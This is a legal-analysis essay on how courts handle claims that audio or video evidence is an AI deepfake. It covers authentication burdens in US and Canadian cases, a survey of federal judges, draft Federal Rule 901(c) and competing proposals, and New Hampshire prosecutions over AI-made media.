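Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot engaged. In *Huang v. Tesla*, his family wanted to question Elon Musk about his recorded statements on the car's abilities. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, because Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) reports that the court rejected the challenge because it rested on a vague possibility. The judge remarked in 2023 that famous people could otherwise say whatever they liked in public and disown it later. Tesla's claim of uncertainty was also weak because the company could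 have asked Musk whether he had made the statements.

The defendant in *State v. Amyda* had better reason to complain about missing evidence, because police never established the digital history of the video used against him. He argued that only someone who had witnessed the events or could explain how the recording was made could authenticate it, and the victim had been asleep at the time. He also cited the best-evidence rule, under which Iowa courts accept a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. According to Brown, the Iowa Supreme Court acknowledged the growing risk of convincing fakes but held in October 2026 that speculation did not raise a genuine question about this video.

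An opponent can also take on the burden of persuasion through the kind of motion he files. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had fought with security guards at a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the footage. He pointed to a specific defect, a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. But he made the claim in a motion about the destruction or alteration of evidence, so he had to prove tampering by a preponderance. The police department and the casino's owner answered with a sworn declaration and a forensic report, and the federal judge found no sign of alteration. If he had only objected to the footage, the owner would still have had to authenticate it, though its forensic report would easily have been enough.

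Requiring a challenger to produce evidence is harder to defend when the challenger cannot get any. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the original equipment. The federal judge refused, because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant was free to argue his point to the jury. He therefore had to argue it without material that might have supported him, much as Seema Misra did without the Horizon data. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, also dislikes the ruling, but because he thinks it invites unsupported claims of manipulation in front of jurors.

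### Specific grounds for doubt

In February 2026, in *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court excluded recordings that nobody had proved fake. The recordings, from a hacked home security camera, appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. A family court had relied largely on them to find that the girl's mother had failed to protect her. An appeals court had agreed, reasoning that any uncertainty about the recordings affected only their weight as evidence, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*.

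The highest court reversed 4–3. A man who had held the videos was skilled with technology. The majority gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the real room, because most fabricated videos start from real pictures of real places.

Two dissenting judges objected that a litigant would now only have to say "deepfake" to force the other side to disprove it, and Capra reads the majority the same way. Judge Singas asked what sort of expert the court would require whenever someone did so, and preferred the federal committee's draft rule, which would make the challenger support the claim first. But the decision may be narrower. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* reports that the majority relied on a combination of facts about these clips, including the bizarre way they came to light and the long time between their creation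 and recovery. A court could require specific grounds for doubt like these and give no weight to a bare claim.

Even on the narrow reading, *M.S.* is hard to reconcile with *Amyda*. The Iowa victim authenticated the video by recognising details of this kind, and a New York court might now consider that method suspect. Her recognition of her own body and the man's hand, as well as the room, would help the prosecution, but a forger who knew her and the man could have used pictures of all three.

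Eighth Circuit judges disagreed over similar doubts in July 2026, when the court declined to rehear *United States v. Belt*. Prosecutors had used home security footage with gaps ranging from a few seconds to more than 22 minutes. It did not show the victim being run over or who was driving at that moment. A relative of a potential suspect had given it to the police, and no witness explained the gaps or how the camera and software worked. The dissent argued from the old *McMillan* factors that the gaps required an explanation, and that courts should be more stringent while AI video is improving so quickly. The argument about the gaps is stronger than the one about technology, because the gaps would have needed explaining before anyone had heard of deepfakes.

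In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the court relied on positive evidence of AI. The plaintiffs offered two videos of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a third exhibit showing the real woman, and found a different accent, cadence and vocabulary, a flat delivery, and mouth movements that did not match the words. In another exhibit, a man in colour stood in front of a black-and-white doorbell-camera image. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account depended on features that only much later iPhones have.

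The judge found that the videos were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case as a sanction. The burden of proof did not affect the outcome because the evidence was far from evenly balanced. Capra calls it one of the worst deepfakes ever made, and a judge who relied on the same signs would miss a more convincing one.

All these disputes had an opponent who could object, but courts can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other person. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana gave NBC News the example of a wife who clones her husband's voice, makes a threatening message and takes it to a courthouse to ask for a restraining order. He expects that a judge would sign the order every time. A rule that applies only once the opponent produces evidence gives the husband no protection until he has already lost his home or his guns. The judge could at least ask to see the phone that received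 the message. The forensic examiner Lars Daniel, whose article the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered, says that a screenshot of a threat with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups is a powerful sign of fabrication.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this advantage in five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal and, in some versions, of the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim increased support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, but the effect largely disappeared when participants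 had watched the scandal on video instead of reading about it.

That last result would reassure courts if it still held, but the researchers ran the experiments before most people had seen a good AI video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot them and made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos. Neither study tested jurors, who hear both sides and have to reach a verdict, but a lawyer who reminds a jury that deepfakes exist is giving much the same warning.

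General doubt about deepfakes most helps the party challenging a recording when the standard of proof is high. Suppose a lawyer's general remarks about deepfakes lower a juror's confidence in a video from 97% to 90%. A civil claim that depends on the video would still succeed. In a criminal trial that depends on it, if proof beyond reasonable doubt requires about 95% confidence, the same remarks would lead the juror to acquit.

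Judges can limit unsupported suggestions that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. He had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case, and a federal appeals court approved its exclusion under Rule 403, which lets judges keep out evidence that is likely to mislead or confuse much more than it helps. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors, with no basis in the evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the federal trial court set aside the judgment the defence had won.

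Criminal defendants can challenge evidence as fake more freely than these decisions suggest, because they do not have to prove anything. A defence lawyer can fairly point out that police never found the device, or that no expert examined the file, since both are gaps in the prosecution's case. The lawyer in *Amyda* went further and argued at trial, without supporting evidence, that the video was fake, but the jury convicted.

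The law professor Edward Cheng thinks the problem will largely resolve itself under the existing rules. He argues that once everyone knows fakes are easy to make, jurors will stop trusting videos on their own and will ask who is vouching for them, as they already do with spoken testimony. Capra answers that many jurors will be fooled before then, and that jurors who distrust recordings in general would doubt genuine ones as much as fakes. Capra's second point is the more serious, because a victim whose only evidence is a recording would lose most if jurors became as skeptical as Cheng expects.

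### What federal judges have seen

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted to know how often these disputes arise, so the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most arose in civil cases.

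These figures count only challenges, so they exclude deepfakes that nobody questioned. In one case that a judge described, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence and an innocent person was indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the court never ruled on whether the evidence was genuine. The facts came out when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes and applications for restraining orders.

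Of the judges who had never handled a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require the challenger to make an initial showing before they inquired further. The researchers classified 679 descriptions of that showing by the minimum the judge would accept.

| What the judge would require | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical finding | 42% |
| A reasoned argument for suspecting a fake | 35% |
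| It would depend on the case | 6% |
| Unsure | 5% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 4% |
| Expert evidence | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 3% |

The main disagreement is therefore whether the challenger needs only a good reason or must produce evidence. Some of these judges would accept a defendant simply saying "I have never been to that city", while others would want the statement in an affidavit. Very few would require an expert, so a challenger without much money could usually still get a hearing.

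Judges who had dealt with a real challenge were less demanding. Of the 17 who answered the question, 8 had required an initial showing. They were also less likely to want the rules on authenticity amended. Five of the 15 who reported a challenge did, compared with 55% of the judges who had never seen a challenge. Fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference may mean that the existing rules work better in practice than judges expect.

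### Canada

The Canadian test closely resembles the American one. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act puts the burden of authenticating an electronic document on the person who offers it, but requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), Ontario judge Brock Jones accepted, without requiring proof, that realistic deepfakes are widespread and can be highly deceptive. The accused had questioned police body-camera footage of his altercation with officers, but Jones declined to infer that anyone had altered it to incriminate him. According to *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026), Jones also warned that improving fakes must not make the hearing on authenticity meaningless.

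In *R. v. Cheng* (2025), another Ontario court treated the possibility of manipulated electronic records as a reason to consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits. The two rulings are compatible because a general risk of forgery does not show that a particular file is forged, but is a good reason to look more closely at files nobody can vouch for.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, relied on both cases in guidance on digital evidence that it released on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the guidance includes checklists for evidence that AI may have created or altered. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that it creates no new law and does not bind courts. It advises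 judges neither to accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it. Unexplained edits, a gap in the file's history, a missing original or somebody's motive to fabricate could support such a claim. The long gaps in the *Belt* footage and the unexplained jolt in *DeMissie* would therefore count as support.

The guidance separates a challenge to the file from a challenge to what the file shows. Logs and storage records can establish that nobody changed a video after it was saved, but a fake can also have an intact record from the time it was saved. The Council also warns against treating the routine use of a system as proof of authenticity. Someone may still alter footage from a camera that works perfectly.

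Judges should also ask who is taking responsibility for the item. A witness who says that somebody else sent him the video, or that he sees no reason to distrust it, shows only that he has a file. The Council does not think such evidence is always inadmissible, but it may deserve less weight. This test would have exposed the weakness of the *Belt* footage, and it requires nothing from an opponent who has no access to the original.

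The Council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether an item is real, particularly with high-quality video. A party who relies on one should explain its method and error rates through an expert. The Council also cites *Mendones* as an example of a court using its existing powers to punish fabrication, but cautions judges against relying on their own ability to spot fakes, since the flaws that exposed the videos in that case may soon disappear.

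Finally, it encourages parties who can expect a dispute over authenticity to preserve the original files and disclose them early. That would help with the problem in *Martinez*, because the defendant could examine the files before a court demanded evidence from him.

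## Draft rules that move the burden when a deepfake claim has support

Canadian judges now have a list of signs that a file may be fake, but the test for admitting the file hasn't changed. Some American drafters want a stricter test for recordings when the opposing party can support its doubts about them. The best-known attempt is a possible new Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has discussed since 2023 but not proposed. The text discussed here comes from Furman's May 2026 report to the committee's parent body.

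### Draft Rule 901(c), clause by clause

Under the first clause, anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, has to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will inquire further. Proponents already face this undemanding test under Rule 901(a), and the draft applies it to the other side. The judge need not believe that the item is fake, as long as a reasonable jury could. A bare remark such as "it might be a deepfake" would not trigger further inquiry, consistent with Capra's view that such a remark must be "a nonevent".

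If the opponent succeeds, the second clause requires the proponent to show the court that the item is "more likely than not authentic" for it to be admitted. The opponent therefore has a burden of production, and the proponent then has a burden of persuasion before the judge.

Under the text of the rule, the opponent makes the first showing, the proponent makes the second, and the item is excluded if the evidence is evenly balanced. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules misstate this arrangement. Furman's summary says that after the first showing "the opponent must prove authenticity", which would require the party calling a recording fake to prove it genuine. Capra's memo mistakenly gives the first showing to the proponent. Elsewhere, the memo describes the court as deciding whether an item is more likely than not a deepfake. That test would not exclude an item when the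 evidence is evenly balanced, because the item would not be probably fake.

The third clause extends the rule to items that need no authenticating witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers, sealed public records and certain certified records. The drafters were thinking mainly of newspapers and other publications, but the clause may matter more for security footage, which a company can authenticate with a written certificate about its recording system.

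The fourth clause requires the opponent to give "reasonable pretrial notice" of the evidence of fabrication, unless the court orders otherwise. Capra considered a fixed deadline of about 30 days, but he expected exceptions to become the norm because a party may discover signs of fakery at any time. At the meeting on 7 May 2026, the members agreed on simpler wording that would also protect co-defendants, and decided not to require written notice. Furman's report ten days later still had the old wording. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants do not want to reveal their strategy. Capra replied that he had added the clause at her department's suggestion.

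The last clause defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, including text. The wording comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. One member said he could not tell from the definition what it covered.

The committee chose "generative AI" over "AI" on the advice of the law professor Rebecca Delfino. She argued that the broader term would let opponents challenge an automatic transcript of speech or a security video that someone had only sharpened. But some sharpening software is generative, including the program in *Puloka*, which added detail that the phone had not captured. The forensic examiner Lars Daniel makes a more useful distinction between adjusting the pixels a camera recorded and inventing new ones.

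Limiting the rule to generative AI has another odd result. A man who swears that the voice on a recording is not his has given evidence that someone else was speaking, but the speaker may have been a human impersonator, whom the draft does not cover. Judge James Dever, who chairs the parent committee, asked why one method of forgery should have its own rule. Capra answered that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect, and that a rule for all forgeries would unsettle other areas, such as social media evidence. Even so, a judge would have to consider how a forgery was made before knowing which standard applies.

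The first clause of draft Rule 901(c) may also need rewording. It uses nearly the same words as "proof sufficient to support a finding," a phrase that the committee, in the same report, proposes to delete from Rule 104(b) because it considers the phrase confusing. Rule 901(a) would keep similar words, though, so judges could rely on decades of decisions about that rule.

### One voicemail under both rules

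Suppose a landlord offers a threatening voicemail as evidence and says his tenant left it. His sister, who has often spoken to the tenant, recognises the voice. If the tenant's lawyer says only that anyone can clone a voice, the jury hears the voicemail under either rule.

Suppose the tenant swears he did not make the call and produces phone records showing no call to the landlord that evening. The landlord has only a copy of the file on his laptop. Under the current Rule 901, the jury still hears the voicemail, because the sister's recognition is enough whatever the tenant produces. The tenant then has to persuade the jurors that the voicemail is fake. Under the draft, a judge could well decide that the oath and the phone records would let a reasonable jury find fabrication. The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that the voicemail is authentic.

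His sister's testimony would hardly help him. Given the figures from the cloning experiment described earlier, it could raise the judge's estimate that the voicemail is genuine above 50% only if that estimate already exceeded 44%. The drafters also think such testimony will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a person who knows the speaker "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake.

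The landlord could still succeed with better evidence, such as the phone that received the message and a phone company's log of a call from the tenant's number at that minute.

| What the parties have | Rule 901 today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant: a remark that voices can be cloned. Landlord: a witness who knows the voice | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| Tenant: a sworn denial and phone records. Landlord: a witness who knows the voice | Jury hears it | Judge probably excludes it |
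| Tenant: a sworn denial and phone records. Landlord: the witness, the original phone and the phone company's log | Jury hears it | Jury probably hears it |

Even if the landlord persuades the judge to admit the voicemail, the tenant can still argue to the jury that it is fake. Capra confirmed this at the May meeting, and Furman compared it to a defendant's claim that the police coerced a confession, which the defendant can raise again before the jury even if the judge admits the confession.

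Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the results in both *M.S.* and *Burnley*. He may be right about *M.S.*, where the New York court excluded the recordings although nobody had produced direct evidence of fabrication, but he is probably wrong about *Burnley*. Burnley declined to swear that the voice was not his, so he offered almost no evidence that could support a finding of fabrication, and the first clause would have stopped him. Even if he had satisfied that clause, Walburn still had Burnley's own earlier affidavit, which repeated much of what the caller said.

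Neither case had a jury. The argument for the second clause is that a judge can keep a fake from jurors it would fool, but in a family court the same judge rules on admissibility and decides the case. A ruling to exclude the recording would still stop her from relying on it, but would not make her better at recognising a fake. The draft therefore offers less protection in the disputes where forged recordings may be most common.

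### Balancing, a judge's ruling and a lawyer's duty

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed an earlier version of Rule 901(c). In the original, the opponent had to show the court that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. To get it admitted, the proponent then had to show that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opponent. But once a judge has found an item probably fake, it has little probative value left to weigh. Grimm and Grossman later lowered the opponent's burden to showing that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. The committee's draft keeps the two steps but replaces the balancing test with a direct ruling on authenticity.

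The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 55% chance that a video of a beating is genuine. The judge would admit it under the committee's draft, but might exclude it under the balancing test because jurors who wrongly believed it could not easily put it out of mind. If the chance is 45% and the video shows only which day a delivery arrived, the judge would exclude it under the committee's draft but might admit it under the balancing test. Balancing takes account of the harm a fake could do, but it also makes rulings hard to predict, since two judges who agree on how likely a video is to be genuine may disagree about how prejudicial it is.

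Delfino's original 2023 proposal would require the proponent of any audiovisual item to authenticate it to the judge, even if the opponent had done nothing to challenge it. The judge would decide whether the item is genuine and, if it is, instruct the jurors to accept it as such. This would prevent lawyers from exploiting the liar's dividend in front of a jury, but judges would have to rule on every home video. The committee's drafters object to that burden because they do not want proponents to have to show from the outset that each recording is not a deepfake. The jury instruction is even harder to justify in a criminal trial, because if a video is the only evidence of the crime, telling jurors to accept it as genuine comes close to telling them to convict.

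Louisiana regulates lawyers instead. Its 2025 Act 250 requires them to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it, and prohibits them from offering, without disclosure, evidence they know or should know is false or artificially manipulated. The act gives the opponent no new right to exclude evidence and does not shift the burden of persuasion. A lawyer who asks a client for the original phone will catch some crude forgeries with little effort. The duty does not cover people who represent themselves, including many who ask for restraining orders. Some federal committee members thought the existing deterrent was strong, since knowingly offering a deepfake is a crime.

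| Design | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine | The jury |
| Committee's draft | Enough for a reasonable jury to find AI fabrication | That the item is more likely than not genuine | The judge, then the jury |
| Grimm and Grossman, revised | Enough for a reasonable jury to find AI fabrication or alteration | That its value as evidence outweighs the prejudice | The judge, then the jury |
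| Delfino, 2023 | Nothing | That the item is genuine | The judge |
| Louisiana's Act 250 | Nothing | The lawyer must have checked the item | The jury, under the ordinary rules |

Other proposals are less developed. One New York bill would exclude evidence created by AI unless independent evidence substantially supports it and the proponent establishes that the use of AI was reliable. The bill would not help with a disputed voicemail, because the court would first have to find that AI created the recording. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 directing the state's Judicial Council to study the problem and write any necessary court rules, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the *URE Committee Agenda and materials* (2025) of Utah's evidence rules advisory committee listed the state's own Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft".

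An AI subcommittee of the body that writes Ontario's civil court rules, with Grossman among the subcommittee's members, has worked on a two-step rule similar to Grimm and Grossman's. Such a rule would apply only to civil cases, so the Canada Evidence Act would still govern a prosecution like *Medow*.

### Whether opponents can make the first showing

At the May meeting, Shapiro asked how any opponent could satisfy the first clause if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra agreed that it would be difficult, but pointed to evidence outside the recording, such as the device it came from or whether it was found among genuine files. Furman thought the clause might be fairly easy to satisfy, because a defendant could swear that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find that statement sufficient. The committee has not settled whether a sworn denial is enough,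 and the draft's effect depends heavily on the answer.

If a sworn denial is enough to move the burden, an opponent without money does not need an expert. Lying under oath is a crime, which may deter some false claims, and Burnley's refusal to swear suggests that the risk matters to some litigants. But Shapiro also feared that defendants would raise deepfake claims at the last minute and force the government to hire experts routinely. A private proponent could be worse off than the government. Suppose a woman seeks damages from a wealthy former husband over threats he left on her phone, and he swears that the voice is not his. She would have to persuade the judge, perhaps against an expert he has hired. She could testify that she received the call and show the judge the phone. Together, these would be much stronger evidence than a friend's recognition of the voice.

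If a sworn denial is not enough, poor litigants may need experts they cannot afford. Federal courts can pay for an expert for a criminal defendant who cannot afford one. In civil cases, a judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 and divide the bill between the parties, but judges seldom do. The reasonable compromise is to accept a specific sworn denial from someone who would know whether the evidence is real, such as the man whose voice is supposedly on a recorded call. A company that disputes a stranger's video does not know whether it is authentic, so it should have to offer more than an oath.

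The technical evidence an opponent wants may also all be on the other side's device. Daniel says that when the parties seriously dispute authenticity, only an examination of the source device consistently gives a reliable basis for calling a recording genuine. The defendant in *Martinez* asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment, and the judge refused. The draft would not have helped him, because Capra deliberately left disclosure to the existing rules of procedure. An opponent who cannot inspect the original cannot support his claim, so the court never inquires into it.

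Without changing the text, a judge could reduce this problem by counting an unexplained refusal to produce the original towards the first showing. Under the Canadian guidance, a missing original already supports a challenge. A proponent who no longer has the phone should be able to explain why, since people often lose or replace phones.

### Genuine recordings that fail the test

A stricter test will exclude some genuine recordings whose proponents have only the file and their own testimony. Whether excluding them is justified depends on how many of the recordings that pass the first step are fake.

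Suppose 100 recordings pass the first step, and proponents then persuade the judge for 60% of the genuine recordings and 20% of the fakes. Jurors disbelieve 10% of the genuine recordings they hear and believe 80% of the fakes they hear. If 50 of the 100 are fake, the present rule produces 45 errors, because jurors disbelieve 5 genuine recordings and believe 40 fakes. The draft produces 31, because 20 genuine recordings never reach the jury, jurors disbelieve 3 others, and they believe 8 fakes. If only 20 are fake, the present rule produces 24 errors and the draft produces 40. On these figures, the draft produces fewer errors only if more than 36% of the recordings that pass the first step are fake.

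The second clause therefore works only as well as the first. If judges accept any sworn denial, guilty people will challenge genuine recordings, and the share of fakes among the challenged recordings will fall. The calculation overstates the damage in one respect, because a party whose recording is excluded can often still testify about what it recorded, as the woman with the threatening voicemail can tell the court what she heard.

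It also assumes that judges are better than jurors at separating genuine recordings from fakes. Capra argues that judges will gain experience because they handle many cases, but at the rate in the Federal Judicial Center's survey, the average judge would see one deepfake challenge about every 70 years. Shapiro doubted that judges could do much better than jurors with fakes that nobody can detect. Judges' real advantage is that they can hold a hearing before trial, demand the phone or the logs, and exclude a video before it affects the jury.

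### Criminal cases

An accused who failed the first step, which requires him to present evidence of fabrication, would lose very little in practice. The requirement looks suspect because the prosecution must prove guilt, but the prosecutor would still have to authenticate the recording under Rule 901(a), and defence counsel could still point out gaps in the evidence. The jury would still need to be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An accused who passed the first step would gain a protection he does not have today, because the prosecutor would have to persuade the judge before the jurors saw the recording.

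The positions at the May meeting fit this analysis. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment, while the Justice Department opposed it. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has urged the committee to address deepfakes, because someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

To make the first showing, though, the accused may have to reveal part of his defence, for example by swearing that he was elsewhere when someone filmed the crime. Rule 104(d) protects a defendant who testifies on a preliminary question from cross-examination on other issues, but it does not clearly prevent prosecutors from later using his testimony. A clause barring that use would make the first showing fairer.

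The draft would also apply to evidence that the defence offers. One member imagined a defendant playing a fake video of a cooperating witness in the middle of a trial, and also objected that the draft would create an asymmetry between prosecution and defence. The government could use the draft against a fake video, but the same standard could exclude a genuine recording that clears an innocent defendant, even though he needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. Any asymmetry should favour the accused, so there is a good case for keeping the lower standard for recordings that a criminal defendant offers.

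### A rule in reserve

The committee has changed its mind about urgency more than once. In November 2024 it backed drafting a deepfake rule, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). It has also held that courts have handled forgeries adequately for years and that this weighs against a special rule, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. By May 2026 it had decided to refine the text but keep it in reserve, mainly because few courts had dealt with deepfakes. Several members thought judges could manage with the existing rules. Others, including Furman, thought AI fakes differed from traditional forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors.

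Counting cases is a poor way to decide when to act, because better fakes would draw fewer challenges and make the problem look smaller. Even with a finished draft, a rule takes years to take effect. Furman told the members that a rule published in the summer of 2026 would not take effect until December 2028, and they then postponed the decision by another year. A draft published in 2027 would probably take effect no earlier than December 2029.

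The committee postponed the decision to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October in Boston. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-backed group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the purpose as deciding whether draft Rule 901(c) and draft Rule 707, which covers evidence acknowledged to be AI-made, are necessary and how to make them workable.

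OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for the courts. These warnings support Capra's view that jurors cannot be left to detect fakes by looking at them, but they also support Shapiro's doubt that judges would do better.

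Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules. The obstacles were the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. The committee has not said how many deepfake disputes would lead it to take up the draft it is holding in reserve.

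## Accusations of AI use in prosecutions, universities and platforms

A prosecutor, university or platform that alleges AI use wants to punish somebody for it, whereas a litigant who calls a recording a deepfake usually wants to keep it out of evidence. The accuser normally bears the burden of proving an offence, but how much this protects the accused depends on the standard of proof and on whether AI use is part of the offence at all.

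### Two acquittals in New Hampshire

On 14 February 2025 Jaxen Cole, an influencer known for motorcycle stunts, posted body-camera footage of himself in the police station at Laconia, New Hampshire. In it, officer John Skehan asks why Cole took off up a hill, then tells him he is obviously the best at what he does and that his videos are a pleasure to watch. Prosecutors said that somebody had manipulated Skehan's voice to make him appear to say things he had not said. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that a grand jury indicted Cole on two felony counts, under a state law that was six weeks old when he posted the clip. Martin's *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* reported his acquittal in September 2026.

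The wording of the law casts doubt on Sandle's view that the verdict shows how hard AI generation is to prove. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which a person's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" so that, for example, he appears to say something he never said. The assistant county attorney spoke publicly of "AI deepfakes", but he did not have to prove that AI made the alterations. The police also had the original footage to compare with the altered version, an advantage few accusers have.

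The prosecution also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and in order to embarrass, harass or otherwise harm the officer. That may have been harder, since most of the invented words were compliments. Cole's lawyer had argued before trial that the clip was satire or parody, which the statute exempts, and that legislators never meant the law to cover it. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them, and the verdict is weak evidence of how hard it is to prove AI involvement.

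Another of the law's exemptions does depend on whether AI was used. It covers media that depend substantially on someone's skill at impersonating another person "without reliance on artificial intelligence". A defendant could claim that a human mimic supplied the voice, and listening alone would not disprove this, as Chandra and colleagues found with skilled impersonators. Under New Hampshire's criminal code, the state must disprove an ordinary defence beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused must prove an "affirmative defence". The deepfake law does not specify which kind the exemption is. If a court treated it as an ordinary defence, the prosecutor would have to prove AI use beyond reasonable doubt.

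A jury in the same county had acquitted the political consultant Steven Kramer in June 2025, although he admitted using AI. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The message encouraged them to save their vote for November. Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. According to WBUR's report of the verdict, he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary. He also argued that the message never named Biden, who had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

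Kramer's admission established that AI was involved, but he was still found not guilty. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, though he may not have paid it. He had disguised the calls so that they appeared to come from a prominent local Democrat, which is objectionable whether or not the voice is AI-generated.

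New Hampshire also has an election law that requires proof of AI use. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, summarises it as a ban on distributing, within 90 days of an election, a message "created using AI" that the distributor knows or should have known is a deepfake, unless it carries a disclosure. That wording would not cover a campaign that hired a voice actor. If a campaign falsely claimed to have hired one, the best evidence against it would probably come from a witness. In Kramer's case, a street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording.

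Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the offence as the deception or harm, whatever tool was used. They can also provide a civil claim, as New Hampshire does by letting the person depicted sue for damages. The ordinary standard in such a suit is the preponderance of the evidence, so an acquittal like Cole's does not settle whether the officer could win.

### Making the accused disprove it

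American constitutional law leaves a legislature little room to keep AI use as part of an offence while presuming that AI was used. The prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt (*In re Winship*, 1970), and a judge cannot tell jurors to presume an element and leave the accused to disprove it (*Sandstrom v. Montana*, 1979). A judge may tell jurors that they are free to infer one fact from another, but only if the inference is more likely than not to be true on the evidence in the case (*County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, 1979).

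Under this last test, whether an instruction is constitutional can depend on the base rate. If AI made only 1% of the items examined, the imaginary detector's flag would leave a 49% probability that AI was used, so an instruction inviting jurors to infer AI use from the flag would fail. The same instruction might survive if AI made 5% of the items.

A legislature could try to relieve prosecutors of proving AI use by removing it from the definition of the crime and making its absence a defence. For example, it could prohibit any humiliating video of a real person, but acquit a defendant who proves that the video is genuine. *Patterson v. New York* (1977) allows states to make defendants prove some defences, as long as the defence does not negate an element of the crime. But the Supreme Court has been much more suspicious of such burdens when they apply to speech. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958),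 it struck down a California procedure that made veterans prove they did not advocate overthrowing the government before they could claim a tax exemption. It feared that people who must prove their speech lawful would avoid saying lawful things.

The Court came close to deciding this question for AI images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). A 1996 federal law had extended the ban on child pornography to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-made ones. The government argued that this was necessary because, as imaging improved, experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child, and guilty people would escape by claiming that it did not. It also pointed out that the law gave defendants a defence if they could prove that the people shown were adults.

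The Court struck the provision down and said that putting this burden on defendants raised "serious constitutional difficulties". It reasoned that someone who did not make the picture may be unable to find out who the actors were, or whether they existed, and that if the government's experts cannot tell, an innocent possessor is unlikely to do better. The Court did not decide whether such a burden could ever be constitutional, because the defence was inadequate anyway, as it did not cover possession or protect someone who made the image entirely on a computer.

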